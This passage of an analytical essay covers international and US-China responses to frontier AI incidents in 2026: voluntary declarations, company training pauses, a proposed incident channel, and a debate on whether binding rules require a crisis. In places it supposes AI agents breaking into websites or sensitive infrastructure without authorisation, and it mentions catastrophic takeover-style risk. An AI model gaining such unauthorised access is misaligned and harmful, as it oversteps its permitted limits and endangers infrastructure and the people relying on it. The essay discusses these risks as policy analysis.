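| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the head of the European Commission | No | United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan |
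| 25 September | Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | No treaty | All other countries |
| 29 September | White House accord | President Trump and six American companies | No | Other governments; Chinese developers |
| 9 November | Paris Declaration | Leaders of six countries, heads of ten companies | No | United States, China, Britain, Germany |
| 19 November | Understanding on military AI | United States and China | No; nothing in writing | All other countries |
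| 23 November | Appeal in Barbados | UN Secretary-General | No | Does not apply |

The companies reacted first. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. By 25 September OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. These pauses delayed the companies' work and took effect sooner than any treaty could have. But each company decided for itself how much to stop and when to restart, and its rivals had no duty to pause too.

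The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway started *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which appeared during the UN General Assembly. It calls for companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also calls for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The text sets no deadline, so a government could endorse it and still spend years exploring the idea.

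The Straits Times notes that the Call did not ask for AI development to slow down, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for a slowdown days earlier. The omission presumably made it easier for governments with different economic interests to sign. The signatories included Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and about a dozen European countries, and others could still join. Singapore, which also signed, proposed a framework convention the same week.

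The White House accord of 29 September was officially about "super intelligence", but it was closer to the companies' daily work. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These arrangements are sensible, but the accord is voluntary. Nobody can take a signatory to court or arbitration for ignoring it, so the AI companies accepted less legal risk than the clothing brands in Bangladesh had.

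Of the six countries in the Paris Declaration, all but France had already signed the September Call. The Paris text had the advantage of including companies, but far fewer governments signed it, and neither of the two countries whose developers lead the field signed either text. UN Secretary-General Guterres, who cannot oblige governments to act, used a speech in Barbados on 23 November to appeal for action on AI, two days after the autonomous weapons talks ended without a promise of binding rules.

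Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, governments had adopted no new binding international rule on frontier AI, whereas five months after Chernobyl they had adopted two treaties. This comparison is a little harsh, because a break-in at a software company is a much smaller event than a radioactive cloud over Europe. The years after Three Mile Island, when the IAEA's guidelines were also voluntary, are a better comparison.

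The effect of the incidents themselves is also uncertain. Companies disclosed most of them in July, but the governments' statements came in late September and November. In between, on 8 September, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety executive, put the chance at more than 10 percent. The General Assembly's annual meeting also gave leaders a convenient occasion to speak. Each of these probably contributed, and nobody can separate their effects.

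One binding response followed the incidents. The European Union used the AI Act, which it had finished two years earlier, to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits Kingdon's account, since the only authority that could require answers was the one with a law already in place.

### The American and Chinese channel

The agreement between the United States and China bears most directly on the fear of losing to a rival. Their officials discussed AI safety on 20 September, and Xi Jinping was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

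Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would justify using it, and who would represent each side on it.

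The Chernobyl notification treaty requires a state to report a nuclear accident when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for notification under an AI version would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

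The choice of trigger would affect how often the governments used the channel. Under Triolo's trigger, they would have been in contact repeatedly during 2026 if the break-ins had involved Chinese or American targets across the border. Under Chan's, they might not use the channel for years, and officials would have little practice when they needed it. Triolo also noted that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it cannot share information it does not have. The European Commission has such a rule and still learned of some cases from the press.

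A channel would be most useful when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote on 15 November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered this. Because an assurance could be a lie, the government receiving it would want evidence, such as the developer's logs, which the developer's government might not want to hand over.

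The two governments sent mixed signals before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. On the 10th, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the 16th, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres.

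In the Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved.

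This goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it has a weaker basis. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. They would need to settle, for example, whether a commander who approves a list of targets in ten seconds is sufficiently involved.

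It is unclear whether the promised dialogue took place in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November. It described a first session in the United States in September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and said officials were arranging the second through the two countries' trade consultations. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month. By early December neither government was known to have confirmed that it had happened. If it did, the participants published no result that attracted attention.

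Using trade officials may be practical, because Bessent and He already meet often. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could then interrupt safety talks, as one over Ukraine interrupted nuclear inspections.

American policy remained openly competitive. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the race, which the United States had to win. According to Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times article *Bessent*, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and added that "whoever wins SI wins". He said he was open to reasonable regulation unless it would destroy trillions of dollars of value. VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". In the two-rival example's terms, the incidents may have raised Washington's estimate of the expected damage, but not enough for it to prefer restraint.

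Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to accept limits. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. McGuire and Chan both expect some benefit from talking, and the two governments did keep talking through a chip dispute and a spying scandal at Nvidia.

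### Does global regulation need a crisis?

Some specialists doubt that governments will do much more until something terrible happens. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Matthijs Maas, that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. He points out that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

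His examples are less simple than they look. Officials had drafted much of the UN Charter by the autumn of 1944, and governments signed it before Japan surrendered. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, and the IAEA didn't begin work until 1957, twelve years after the bombing. A crisis gives governments a reason to act, but rivals may still refuse the particular rule on offer, so an AI disaster may not bring Washington and Beijing to an agreement.

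Chesterman himself names two cases that complicate the rule. Governments can sometimes act swiftly, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, but they can also fail to act on a crisis whose causes scientists largely agree on, as with climate change. He thinks AI is harder than either because it develops quickly, experts disagree and governments are even less willing to coordinate.

Others argue against waiting for an incident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that lethal AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out in advance how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, demanded in November that lawmakers pause advanced AI development and said the pause could not wait until 2027.

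Waiting for a crisis makes sense only if the first disaster leaves enough people, institutions and goodwill to write the rules. Passenger shipping, coastal towns and the nuclear industry all recovered from their disasters. If Coxon's fear is right, an AI disaster might leave no one to write rules. A smaller disaster could also make agreement harder. After Chernobyl, everyone knew whose reactor had exploded, but after an AI attack on a power grid, the victim might blame a foreign government and retaliate instead of negotiating.

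Some history also supports waiting. Chesterman draws on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to change by the time they are clear. As an example of an early rule that reached too far, Chesterman cites a 1984 American computer crime law that, read literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with a spouse. The Supreme Court did not substantially narrow it until 2021. Chesterman also thinks that restrictions imposed in 2001 caused American stem-cell research to fall behind.

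The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, of April 2021, contained no specific duties for general-purpose models because the Commission was thinking about systems with a fixed purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. Lawmakers added those duties during the negotiations, and did much of that work after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the EU had passed the first draft quickly, it would have had few legal grounds for questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but it would have had a law to amend. Amending an existing law is usually faster than writing a new one, as WHO members found with the International Health Regulations.

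An early rule can also do harm by seeming adequate. British officials did not update the lifeboat scale, a preventive rule, as ships grew, and the *Titanic*'s owners could truthfully say that the ship carried more boats than the rule required.

Rules written in a hurry after a disaster can also go wrong because lawmakers know a great deal about one accident and may neglect others. In March 1915 the US Congress passed a law that required more lifeboats, largely because of the *Titanic*. That July the owners of the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes steamer that was already unstable, added boats and rafts to its upper decks. Three weeks later the ship rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton has argued that the extra weight finally capsized it.

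Germany's response to Fukushima is a more disputed case. The government shut its oldest reactors within days, and in the summer of 2011 parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year, because coal plants replaced some of the lost electricity and polluted the air. Supporters of the phase-out would also count the accidents and waste it avoided. Germany could move so fast because politicians could return to a phase-out law passed by an earlier government in 2002, and having a text ready makes a quick decision possible whether or not the text is good.

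Sceptics of early rules usually argue about how likely lawmakers are to pick the right danger, and their opponents about how large the disaster would be, though neither side has good evidence for its estimate. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why both estimates matter. Suppose an early rule costs $10 billion a year and would halve a 2 percent yearly chance of a $2 trillion disaster if it addressed the right danger. If it does, it saves an expected $20 billion a year (1 percent of $2 trillion). If there is only a 40 percent chance that lawmakers have picked the right danger, the expected saving falls to $8 billion and the rule is not worth its cost. But if the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the same uncertain rule saves an expected $20 billion a year.

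The calculation also treats all early rules alike, but some impose very little burden and are useful whichever danger turns out to be real. Lawmakers can require incident reporting without knowing what will go wrong. The reports would also provide the evidence that sceptics want before they accept stricter rules. In Chesterman's account of Maas's book, Maas is wary of banning particular AI techniques, because they have both good and bad uses, and would have governments focus on what systems can do.

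Other preparation is more contentious. In Caixin, Abiri (2026) argued that American and Chinese officials should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A common list of tests would be useful to have in reserve, but companies would object as soon as governments began to write it, even if no one planned to make it binding. Limits on training are further off. A campaigning research group wrote the most detailed draft treaty that contains them, and even a disaster is unlikely to turn it into law within months if American and Chinese officials have never discussed it.
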